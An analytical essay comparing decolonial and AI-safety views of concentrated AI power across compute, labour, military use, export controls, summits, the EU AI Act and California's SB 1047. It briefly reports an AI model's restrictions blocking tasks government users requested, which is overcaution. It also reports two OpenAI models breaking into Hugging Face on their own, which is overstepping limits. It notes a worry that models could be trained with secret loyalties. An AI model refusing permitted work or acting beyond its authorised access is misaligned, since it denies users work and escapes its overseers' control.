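Some people who signed the pause letter were already worried about company power in spring 2023. Struckman and Kupiec, students writing for a university course, interviewed 21 of the signatories. They had emailed the first hundred with public addresses, along with nearly every early signatory from their own university, and asked each for a half-hour interview or, if they didn't have time, a short form. The interviewees came from five continents and included retired academics, law professors and chief executives.

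Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, said that a few companies knew they were close to becoming more powerful than the largest states. Alan Winfield, who studies robot ethics in Bristol, objected that "mega companies" were profiting from publicly funded science. Alejandro Bernardin, a biologist in Chile, feared that a single company could take "all the power and all the jobs", with no good way to share out the money. His worry resembles the argument that Kulveit and colleagues published two years later.

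Other answers resembled decolonial critique. Struckman and Kupiec took the term "AI colonialism" from Hao's 2022 MIT Technology Review article, *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order*. Winfield was angry that Kenyan content moderators were poorly paid and lacked psychological support. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not want the whole world to use an AI shaped by a narrow group of young Western developers. However, Yu-Ting Kuo, a former Microsoft executive and one of the people quoted most in that part of the paper, had not signed the letter.

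Struckman and Kupiec did not count how many people raised each concern, so the interviews don't show how common these views were. They held most of the interviews in late April and early May, several weeks after Gebru and her co-authors published their reply, which may have influenced some answers. Most of the contributors did not expect an apocalypse, so many were probably not safety advocates in any strong sense.

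The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, has since made power central to its campaigns. On its page *Artificial Intelligence*, the institute introduces its Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 with a warning about replacing humans "in ever more roles, concentrating power in unaccountable institutions".

### The two accounts compared

The table below compares the two accounts of five sources of power. The decolonial entries draw mainly on Muldoon and Wu, Mohamed and colleagues, Birhane, Mhlambi and Gebru. The safety entries draw on 80,000 Hours, *AI-Enabled Coups* and Kulveit and colleagues. Members of each group disagree on some points, so each entry gives a common position.

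| Source of power | Account | What happens | Who is harmed | When | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Decolonial | A few firms own the data centres and cables, and use other people's minerals, land and water | Communities near mines and data centres, and local developers who depend on foreign firms | Now | Computing clusters that communities own, and smaller models |
| Compute | Safety | The developer with the most capacity runs the largest AI workforce and may pull out of reach | Everyone without access to the best systems | Possibly within years, if AI automates AI research | Data centres in more democracies, wider access and disclosure of capabilities |
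| Data | Decolonial | Companies take text, images and personal records, and make Western categories the standard | People who supply the data, and those whose languages and knowledge the models neglect | Now | Community control over data and what it is for |
| Data | Safety | Developers could use training to build in secret loyalties or biased advice | Citizens and officials who rely on AI | As reliance on AI grows | Independent audits and better security at developers |
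| Labour | Decolonial | Companies buy cheap labelling, assembly and mining, and keep most of the gains | Low-paid workers, mostly in poorer countries | Now | Better pay, unions and labour law that governments enforce |
| Labour | Safety | AI replaces workers, soldiers and officials, who lose their bargaining power | Almost everyone | As automation spreads | Human control of important decisions, and taxes on AI revenue |
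| Capital | Decolonial | Profits go mainly to Western owners, who use them to buy more inputs | Poorer countries and small developers | Since colonial rule | Breaking up corporations and building local alternatives |
| Capital | Safety | Income moves from wages to owners, and one firm or country might outgrow the rest | People who live from their work | Over years or decades | Sharing the gains, and more developers at the frontier |
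| State ties | Decolonial | Rich countries and companies write the rules, and companies test products where the law is weak | People whom the rules leave out or fail to protect | Now | A real part in rule-making for affected countries and communities |
| State ties | Safety | A leader uses loyal AI to seize the state, or the state stops needing its citizens | Citizens, including those of democracies | Once AI can do the work of officials and soldiers | AI that obeys the law, and control divided between institutions |

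Decolonial critics and safety advocates agree most about capital and compute. Both think that money buys computing capacity, that capacity produces better models, and that better models bring in more money. Both also expect governments to help the leading companies for national advantage. Neither explanation depends on executives having bad intentions, since competition or the search for profit would push well-meaning people in the same direction.

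The two accounts seem furthest apart on labour. Decolonial critics complain that the industry uses too many badly paid workers, while safety advocates fear that it will need too few workers of any kind. Both could be right, at different times. If AI learns to label its own training data, the workers in Nairobi will lose even their poor wages, and their work will remain in products they do not own.

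The two groups can agree on a cause and still disagree about the remedy, as they might over compute. 80,000 Hours suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States, so that no single country controls the ability to run AI. A critic who has followed the Chilean disputes over water would ask who lives near the new data centres and who owns them. If an American company owns them, much of the control may stay in the United States.

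Both groups also worry about who controls knowledge, although safety advocates write less about it. 80,000 Hours worries that a small group in charge of advanced AI would impose its own values permanently, and asks readers to imagine the Victorians' moral blind spots as permanent policy. Many of the people the Victorians ruled did live under policies that reflected those blind spots. Muldoon and Wu raise a present-day version of the same concern when they criticize who chooses the categories in a dataset.

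### A harm in itself or a path to a later one

Decolonial critics regard concentrated power as a harm that has already arrived, and no later disaster is necessary to make it wrong.

Safety advocates are more divided than their critics sometimes assume. 80,000 Hours calls today's concentration of power "a problem in its own right", citing the more than 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day. It also gives weight to the view that political disempowerment is unjust even under a kind ruler. But it stresses that power is still widely spread, since no company earns as much as 1% of world output. It considers the subject urgent because power might become much more concentrated and stay that way forever. Even that concern is a minority interest within AI safety. 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people working on it, and ranks a takeover by AI itself as more pressing.

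Kulveit and colleagues fit neither description neatly. They see the permanent loss of human influence as the catastrophe itself, rather than a step towards some other event. This brings them closer to decolonial critics, who also object to people losing control over the institutions that govern their lives. The two groups still differ about timing, and about whether "humanity" is a useful name for those who lose influence, since a decolonial critic would ask which people had it to begin with.

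The difference matters most when the two aims conflict. If a single company controlled nearly all frontier AI, and auditors could prove that its systems were safe, lawful and free of secret loyalties, many safety advocates would be greatly relieved, though not those who fear gradual disempowerment. Decolonial critics would still object to how the company treated its labellers and to its authority over what counts as knowledge. If communities in fifty countries instead owned frontier models and had built them on fair terms, most decolonial complaints about ownership and labour would no longer apply, although Gebru would still consider such general models unsafe. Many safety advocates would be more alarmed than before, because fifty developers could each lose control of a system or let someone use it to make a weapon.

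## Concentration in states: armies, export controls and AI summits

Decolonial critics and safety advocates both fear governments as well as companies. Decolonial critics expect states to use AI for surveillance and war, and rich states to use it to keep poorer ones dependent. Safety advocates expect states to race one another to develop AI, and some fear that an official could use it to seize power. The two groups' views are closest on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and further apart on export controls. Some safety advocates support these controls, which leave the most capable AI in a few countries.

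### War, surveillance and unequal deals

A 2024 policy paper for T20 Brasil, the think-tank forum that advised the G20 group of large economies during Brazil's presidency, sets out the critics' fear of armed states. It calls for the G20 to end all public funding for military AI, and cites the Gospel, a system the Israeli army uses to select bombing targets in Gaza. It also calls for a ban on police use of biometric systems, with no exception for migrants and refugees.

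Other critics worry about the agreements that weaker governments sign. Chinasa Okolo, who studies African AI policy and works at the United Nations, told the AI Now Institute about a health-data partnership that would give the United States access to sensitive Kenyan data for decades. She also said Meta had helped draft national AI strategies in countries such as Nigeria. A government without its own technical experts may not notice what a contract allows a company to take.

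Critics also distrust governments in the global South. In an essay written with Indian colleagues, the AI Now Institute says that many applications of India's digital public infrastructure, which includes a national identity system, enable surveillance. Automated welfare decisions have excluded people from benefits, with little accountability. India also exports software platforms to other Southern countries, so moving power from the United States to India would not necessarily help the people with the least power.

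### AI Now on national-security language

The AI Now Institute mainly criticizes governments for protecting the companies they ought to regulate. *AI's False Gods* (2025), a chapter of the institute's *Artificial Power*, argues that companies and officials turn a few American firms into national assets by describing AI as a race with China. Holding those firms to account then seems to harm the country, and the government has a reason to give them subsidies, energy and contracts until they are too strategically important to fail. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, is quoted on its website calling the national-security argument "simply a cover for these companies to concentrate even more power and funding".

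Companies have used the argument for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 Senate testimony, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, as an early example. AI Now lists later ones, including campaigns against a federal data-protection law and against a package of antitrust reforms in 2022. OpenAI has since argued that national security requires a broader right to train AI on copyrighted work. The National AI Research Resource, a plan for public computing capacity, began as a counterweight to the largest companies, but in 2024 the Biden administration recast it as a project for national competitiveness.

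These examples show that companies often make the argument, but not how often it determines the outcome. Congress fails to pass laws for many other reasons, and the government won its monopoly case against Google despite the supposed race.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) extends the criticism to safety advocates themselves. It draws on the work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later developed methods for judging the risks of nuclear power. Starr thought that experts should measure a risk and that democratic institutions should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations now do both jobs. According to the paper, these groups use the race with China and speculative existential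 risks to justify putting AI into military systems that would fail older safety standards.

The earlier paper *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that policymakers concentrate on whether AI could help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. It argues that this focus leaves little room to discuss what armies already do with AI, such as surveillance and choosing targets.

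The criticism fits some AI companies better than it fits safety advocates in general. OpenAI, Meta and Google have opened their technology to military use since the start of 2024, and Google dropped a long-standing ban on weapons work to do so. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, wants legal limits on military AI. Starr's division of labour might appeal to safety advocates, since the pause letter said unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions.

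### From AI safety to AI security

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models. On 14 February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that it would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's work on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. LBC's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported fears that the government was moving away from safety altogether.

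The UK AI Safety Institute's change of name to the AI Security Institute worried AI Now, which might have been expected to welcome the loss of the word "safety". In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf noted that the institute had formed a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory just as AI companies were moving into national security. She argued that frontier models are themselves a security risk, because they are open to cyber-attack and adversaries could extract sensitive training data from them. She welcomed signs that the institute might investigate this, but feared it would test the models superficially and give them "a clean chit before they are ready". She wanted independent evaluators whom industry partnerships could not influence.

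The American government renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. According to Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), the American and British institutes now focus only on security risks. Researchers who study bias lost more from this than safety advocates did, because safety advocates already wanted governments to test for dangers such as biological weapons and cyber-attacks.

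### Safety advocates on military AI

Safety advocates have no common position on military AI, as a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed. Anthropic refused to let the American military use its Claude models for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. The Pentagon gave it until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to drop both restrictions. *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (Bond and Brumfiel, 2026) reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use AI in those ways. Sam Altman said OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits.

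Tegmark praised both companies but did not want to depend on them. In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026), he wrote that basic rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and asked lawmakers to put the limits into law. Human Rights Watch came to a similar conclusion a few days later in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). It took the Pentagon's decision as a sign that the military would not restrain itself, and urged governments to strengthen safeguards.

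Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons is much narrower. Its statement on the dispute says that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's AI is too unreliable to run them. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon make the technology more reliable. T20 Brasil, which wants no public money spent on military AI, would probably not accept that as a compromise. The limit on surveillance also protects only people in the United States, and the populations that decolonial critics write about mostly live elsewhere.

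The Pentagon responded by labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. In August a federal judge found the Pentagon's measures "illegal and baseless" (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). In September an appeals court in a parallel case upheld the label by two votes to one. The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). It held that the president and the secretary of war must decide how to balance the risks. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

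The case complicates AI Now's argument, because the government used national security against an AI company. AI Now had partly foreseen this, writing in 2025 that the Trump administration would probably expect the industry to serve the state's interests more closely. National-security language seems to protect companies as long as they cooperate. The case also illustrates a problem for safety advocates who worry about coups, which is that a company able to refuse an order is a check on the government but is itself unelected.

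### Export controls and access to compute

Export controls are the hardest of these policies to judge. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips, and only a few companies can design or make the best ones. The United States can therefore slow another country's AI development by restricting chip sales to it.

The safety case for export controls is the same as the case for tolerating some concentration. If fewer developers have enough chips, they face less pressure to hurry, and accidents and misuse are less likely. Amodei also warns that authoritarian governments might use AI to gain military dominance, and gives this as a reason for the United States to stay ahead.

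Some of the burden falls on countries that are not in the race. The Belfer Center at Harvard finds that export controls, on top of the high cost of staff, data and computing, make building national AI models prohibitive for smaller states. The Biden administration's "diffusion framework" of January 2025 would have made the hierarchy explicit by letting eighteen allies buy advanced chips freely while restricting most other countries. None of the eighteen was in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. The Trump administration scrapped the framework in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

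AI Now objects that existential-risk arguments help justify such controls by making AI look all-powerful, and that this strengthens the leading companies. But it admits that chip restrictions have hurt some American firms, including Nvidia, the largest chip designer. Nvidia has responded by promoting "sovereign AI", the idea that each country should produce its own AI. A government that follows this advice will probably rely less on American chatbots but more on Nvidia.

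Export controls may also make the race worse, because a Chinese government that expects permanent exclusion has a strong reason to hurry. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that treating AI as a contest only one side can win raises the risk of conflict between the United States and China, possibly over Taiwan.

Defenders of export controls can reply that most countries do not need a frontier model. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, agrees that no state outside the United States and China can secure every part of the AI supply chain. But it says these states can get AI good enough for their strategic needs without building at the frontier, because open models have consistently caught up within months. Ending the controls would also do little for a language laboratory in Ghana, because the richest buyers would get most of the extra chips,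 and the Gulf states have far more to spend than most of Africa.

However, the point about open models weakens the case for the controls, because if other countries can catch up within months, the controls provide only months of safety. Smuggling shortens that time further. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, judges in *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* that smuggling has probably undermined the American controls significantly, and it treats this as a reason to enforce them better.

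A delay also makes AI safer only if the leading country uses the time to be careful. The Trump administration revoked Biden's executive order on AI and made it official policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". While that remains the aim, the safety argument for preserving an American lead is fairly weak, although the military argument may still hold.

Countries that fear dependence are trying to catch up. Chatham House (2026) expects investment in AI for both civilian and military use to help some smaller powers. It thinks the result may be a world with more centres of AI power but also more fragmentation and emphasis on security. Decolonial critics and safety advocates could both dislike that outcome, because armies would hold more of the power even though it would be less concentrated.

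### The summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have also discussed AI at a series of international summits. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and it focused on the safety of advanced models. An attendee of a later summit wrote for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that the Bletchley summit was small enough to fit into three rooms. Twenty-eight countries, including China, Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria, signed a declaration on AI's risks.

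More than 100 experts, human-rights organisations and trade unions wrote to Sunak to object. According to Deccan Herald's *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public*, they wanted attention to present harms, such as management by algorithm, inaccurate profiling and biometric surveillance. Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, made a similar point in a speech alongside the summit, calling existential threats profound but adding that some present harms "also feel existential" to many people. The sixteen signatories of the digital-justice letter had argued much the same six months earlier.

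South Korea hosted the next summit in May 2024, where leading companies made voluntary safety commitments. The Paris summit of February 2025, co-hosted by India, turned to AI in the public interest. Civil-society groups argued there that public-interest AI would fail unless governments also dealt with the largest companies' dominance. President Macron instead highlighted about €110 billion of promised investment in France. Britain and the United States refused to sign the final statement, and Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* quotes the British complaint that it lacked "practical clarity".

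AI Now's objections apply to the whole series of summits. Attendance has typically been by invitation, and hosts have reserved the second day for closed meetings between governments and industry, with very few civil-society groups present. Voluntary pledges can create an illusion of progress while companies carry on as before. The formal agreements also cover future risks from the most advanced systems much more than labour, competition or children's safety.

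India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in the global South. Research ICT Africa counts 88 signatory countries and $250 billion pledged for infrastructure and localised research and development. AI Now Institute's *Beyond Impact Lingo* describes the commitments as vague and mostly about getting more people to use AI. It also notes that India used the summit to align itself with Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on supply chains for chips and AI.

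### What Reframing Impact proposed

AI Now, the Aapti Institute in India and The Maybe had prepared for the New Delhi summit with Reframing Impact, a series of twelve interviews. AI Now Institute's *Introducing the Series* lists the contributors, who include Gebru, Birhane and Hao as well as people less associated with decolonial critique, such as Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister.

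The organisers thought the summit was using good words, such as "sovereignty" and "democratisation", to sell the usual products. They considered rejecting these words but decided to give them more exact meanings. If a government promises to democratise AI, for example, they would ask whether people will control the technology or only get access to a chatbot. They also want campaigners to demand evidence for claims about jobs and the climate, and to examine the international deals behind AI projects. They think small local developers should pool their computing capacity and bargain together, much as Gebru's federation would.

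Okolo's advice is the most useful to governments. She recommends that they hire analysts to work out what an AI system will cost after the first few cheap years, look closely at who gets the data, and ask other Southern governments what has worked. A health ministry could do all of this without waiting for an international agreement, although this would not give it more chips.

### Whether the global South gained a say

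Southern governments gained some influence over what the summits discussed. India helped host two of them, and the official theme moved from safety to "impact". But the summits do not feed into the formal multilateral process, and their declarations cannot bind a company or change an American export rule. AI Now also doubts that India's start-ups will gain much power while large foreign companies control the models and computing capacity they rely on.

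Researchers from the South gained more of a chance to be heard than a say in decisions. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's attendee suggests that even a small summit in the North would now include AI Safety Asia and the Global South Network on AI Safety & Evaluation. These groups show that AI safety is not only a Northern concern. Project Liberty's *Alignment for a Pro-Human AI Future* reports that during the New Delhi summit, the Aapti Institute and Chatham House helped to convene a roundtable to draft recommendations for the next summit, which Switzerland will host in 2027. Governments at that summit will not have to follow the recommendations.

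## The EU AI Act: separate campaigns for the same rule

The European Union's AI Act binds companies, unlike the summits' declarations, and officials can fine those that break it. The most disputed question about the Act was whether to place duties on the developers of general-purpose models or only on the businesses that use them. Decolonial critics, safety advocates and accountability groups all wanted duties on developers. They mostly campaigned separately, though members of different groups twice signed the same text.

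### Developers or deployers

The European Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI by its use. It banned a few uses, set strict rules for "high-risk" ones such as screening job applications, and left most others alone. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, has no fixed use, so it did not count as high-risk and most of the rules did not apply to its developer.

Under the proposal, a small Dutch company that built a CV-sorting tool on a large American model would have had to test the tool, document it and answer to regulators. If the tool marked women down because of something in the model's training data, the company could not inspect or change that data. The American developer could do both, but the proposal would not have required it to.

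Industry wanted to keep this arrangement. Open Future's *BSA publishes open letter on GPAI* (2022) reports that ten European software associations asked the EU to leave general-purpose AI out of the Act, partly because the rules would burden open-source developers. Microsoft later urged the Commission to focus regulation on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". Developers cannot foresee every use of a model, and rules for the model also affect people who use it only for harmless tasks such as writing poems. These are reasons to divide the duties between developers and deployers, as the campaigners proposed. Deployers would have remained responsible for what they control, such as human oversight of the CV tool.

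### What each campaign asked for

The earliest joint text, *Call for better protections of people affected at the source*, came out in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. In it, the Future of Life Institute and The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on the governance of advanced AI, joined eight digital-rights and civil-liberties groups, including Access Now and European Digital Rights. They asked for developers of general-purpose systems to meet all the requirements for high-risk AI. They argued that only a handful of very rich companies build such systems, and that a fault in one can spread to hundreds of products.

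In April 2023, AI Now published its own brief, *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”*, written by staff of AI Now, DAIR, Mozilla and other organisations. They wanted a broad definition of general-purpose AI and regulation at every stage, from collecting data to selling the product. They argued that some harms, such as hate speech or the leaking of private medical documents, start in the model, and that a business building on the model cannot remove them.

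*FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) set out the Future of Life Institute's demands that July, which also included duties for every developer of general-purpose AI. Both documents attacked a clause in a draft from the Council, which represents the member states. The clause would have exempted developers who "explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in the instructions of use". Both objected that large companies would use a disclaimer to escape their duties and leave compliance to smaller companies.

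The two campaigns differed on which systems mattered most. AI Now's brief covered everyday models too, such as one that a government adapts to allocate welfare benefits. Brakel and Uuk wanted a definition that captured "only the most disruptive systems", including future ones that could plan or make dangerous chemicals. They cited both bias against marginalised communities and the risk of chemical, biological and cyber weapons.

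The two campaigns also disagreed about testing. Brakel and Uuk wanted accredited outside auditors to certify each model before its release, using a range of benchmarks. AI Now's brief said that no settled tests existed, and that narrow ones could turn regulation into "a superficial checkbox exercise". It called for civil-society groups to help decide what to test.

Brakel and Uuk also proposed that developers check who their customers are and cut off those who misuse a model. This could prevent harm, but it would also let the largest companies police the small businesses that depend on them. Brakel and Uuk foresaw part of this problem and wanted to stop developers from using the checks to gain a competitive advantage.

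Both documents treated concentration of power as a reason to regulate developers. Brakel and Uuk noted that OpenAI alone had 25 times the advanced computing capacity of the United Kingdom, and expected European companies to remain dependent on foreign models. AI Now's brief warned of dependence on developers' cloud services. Neither document used a theory of colonialism. The brief listed data annotation among the stages to regulate, but made no demands about annotators' pay or working conditions.

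### Who signed, and what makes a coalition

The signatories of AI Now's brief are surprising after that spring's quarrels. Gebru and Birhane signed it, as did Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement the following month. So did six people from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British organisation that researches risks from advanced AI, and four from The Future Society. According to the Mozilla Foundation, 57 people and organisations joined the brief's eight lead authors.

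However, the safety researchers signed as individuals. The nine institutional signatories included AI Now, DAIR and AlgorithmWatch, but no safety organisation. The Future of Life Institute, whose pause letter Gebru and her co-authors had attacked on 31 March, is not among the signatories.

Groups lobby in parallel when they ask for the same rule, each for its own reasons. In a coalition, organisations agree on demands, sign them together and defend one another's priorities when lawmakers offer to trade one for another. Safety advocates and accountability groups formed a small coalition on a single demand in the October 2022 letter. AI Now's brief showed that decolonial critics and safety researchers could agree on a text, but it did not commit their organisations to work together.

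Even the earlier partnership did not extend to every later campaign. In 2023, as the final negotiations approached, 13 organisations drafted Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*, which again asked for clear duties on developers of general-purpose AI. The drafters included seven of the eight rights groups from the October letter, but not the Future of Life Institute or The Future Society. They also included a platform for the rights of undocumented migrants, whose concerns are close to those of decolonial critics, but the statement is mainly the work of the accountability groups.

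### Industry access and the three governments

All these groups had much less access to lawmakers than industry did. *Byte by byte* (2023), by the Brussels lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, counted 277 meetings on AI that members of the European Parliament registered in 2023, up to 12 October. Companies and trade associations had 185, about two-thirds, up from 56% in 2019 to 2022. Civil-society groups had one in ten. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, 84 with industry, including ten with Google, and 12 with civil society.

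These figures cover only registered meetings and measure access rather than influence. But the timing suggests the access mattered. Meetings peaked at 67 in March 2023, when Parliament's lead negotiators proposed classifying systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. By June, Parliament had dropped that idea and voted for lighter duties on all "foundation models", the large models on which companies build other products.

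Corporate Europe Observatory used evidence from both AI Now and The Future Society, a safety group, to criticize the companies. But it also argued that the focus on existential risk had helped those companies gain political access and distract from present harms.

In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. In an informal paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), they proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead. Developers would publish a "model card" describing each model's abilities and limits, and would face no penalties at first. A parliament official called the proposal "a declaration of war", according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023).

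France and Germany each had an AI company to protect. TIME's *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* describes how France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha campaigned against the rules. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised Mistral and owned part of it. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that regulating only applications was "the only way to prevent US regulatory capture".

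Mensch was also appealing to a fear of concentrated power. Rules that Google can easily afford might ruin a start-up, leaving Europe even more dependent on American companies. This is a fair objection to heavy duties on every model, but a weaker one to the two-tier plan then under discussion, which would have reserved the strictest duties for the most capable models. The three governments opposed that plan too, perhaps because they expected their own companies to reach the upper tier soon.

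Safety advocates and other experts protested. In *Protect the EU AI Act*, the Future of Life Institute called voluntary codes and model cards "weak substitutes for mandatory regulation". A group of AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, objected that small businesses would face government rules while a handful of large companies regulated themselves. AI Now had made nearly the same objection in April.

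### What the Act requires

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act became law in 2024. It requires developers of all general-purpose models to document them, inform the businesses that build on them, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these requirements.

Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. As passed, the Act presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and lets the Commission designate others.

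The table compares the main demands with the Act as passed.

| Demand | Who asked for it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for developers of all general-purpose models | AI Now's brief, Brakel and Uuk, rights groups | Yes, but much lighter than the high-risk rules |
| No escape by disclaimer | AI Now's brief, Brakel and Uuk | Mostly, because the duties attach to the model itself |
| Stricter duties above a compute threshold, even for open models | RCG, a group working on global catastrophic risks | Yes |
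| Outside certification before release | Brakel and Uuk | No |
| Checks on customers | Brakel and Uuk | No |
| A say for civil society in how developers test models | AI Now's brief | Partly, through consultation |

The upper tier is closest to what safety advocates wanted, though the Future of Life Institute had not asked for it in this form. Brakel and Uuk had opposed sorting general-purpose systems into classes, because companies might change how they sold a model to avoid the stricter rules.

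A compute threshold is easy to apply before anyone uses a model, but it measures danger poorly. Google (2023) told negotiators that any upper tier should depend on what a model can do. This was reasonable, although Google also wanted to leave the method of measuring capability to voluntary codes. The threshold also misses a small model that wrongly denies thousands of people their benefits. The Act relies on its rules for high-risk uses in such cases.

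### The code of practice

The Act left many details to a code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply. The Commission appointed thirteen experts, including Bengio, to lead the drafting, and more than 1,000 participants gave feedback. Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* reports complaints that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI had privileged access. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach".

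Current and former lawmakers complained in a letter published by Fortune (2025) that the code's third draft, released in March 2025, made tests for large-scale discrimination and disinformation "entirely voluntary". Under the final code, published that July, developers of the most powerful models must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, including those to fundamental rights, but have more freedom to decide which ones count. Safety advocates thus got firmer commitments on their main concerns than critics got on discrimination.

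### Delay and enforcement

The Commission then moved to loosen other parts of the Act. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) described a draft that would give some companies a one-year grace period on the high-risk rules. The final amendments went further. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027. Lawmakers also added one ban, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, which the European Commission's *AI Act* lists as the ninth prohibited practice.

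Meta lobbied hard during this period. An analysis on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website counts 38 meetings between the company and far-right members of the current Parliament, up from one in the previous term. Ten governments, including those of Germany, France and Italy, have also pressed for lighter rules on industrial AI, according to Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules*.

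The delay mostly affects rules on hiring, credit, policing and migration, which matter greatly to rights groups and decolonial critics. The rules for general-purpose models kept their timetable. A safety group that cared only about the most powerful models could have accepted this bargain, but a coalition would have had to decide whether to fight it. The Future of Life Institute was still making its own submissions in April 2026, when its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) responded to the Commission's plans for inspecting models.

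Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit that evaluates the models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

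Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. The Office has also opened channels for whistleblowers, for businesses that build on the models and for complaints from the public. Anyone may complain about a suspected breach, apparently including a data labeller in Nairobi. But the Act sets no standard for labellers' pay or working conditions, and neither AI Now nor the Future of Life Institute asked for one in their 2023 proposals.

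## Coalitions for state laws and against OpenAI's restructuring

Safety advocates and accountability groups worked together more closely in California than they had in Brussels. California bills often have sponsors, outside organisations that help a legislator write a bill and then campaign for it. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced a bill on frontier models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* names three sponsors for it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

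The Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the group that organised the extinction statement. Economic Security California Action campaigns on poverty and corporate power. Encode Justice, now called Encode, is a youth organisation. It began in 2020 by opposing algorithms in bail decisions and later also took up catastrophic risk. None of the three is a decolonial organisation.

### What each partner wanted from SB 1047

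The sponsors gave legislators different reasons to pass the bill. CalMatters' *SB 1047* reproduces the official analyses, which quote the sponsors' letters. The Center for AI Safety cited its extinction statement and wrote that the next generation of models might have new dangerous capabilities. Economic Security California Action wrote mainly about the market, arguing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft control access to cloud computing and large models, two of the most expensive resources an AI business needs. These companies also own businesses that use these resources, so they can give better prices to the firms they favour.

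Early versions of the bill dealt with both concerns. Besides the safety rules, Wiener included two measures on competition:

- Cloud companies and developers of the largest models would have to publish their prices and could not discriminate unlawfully between customers.
- The state would create CalCompute, a public cluster of computers for researchers, start-ups and community groups.

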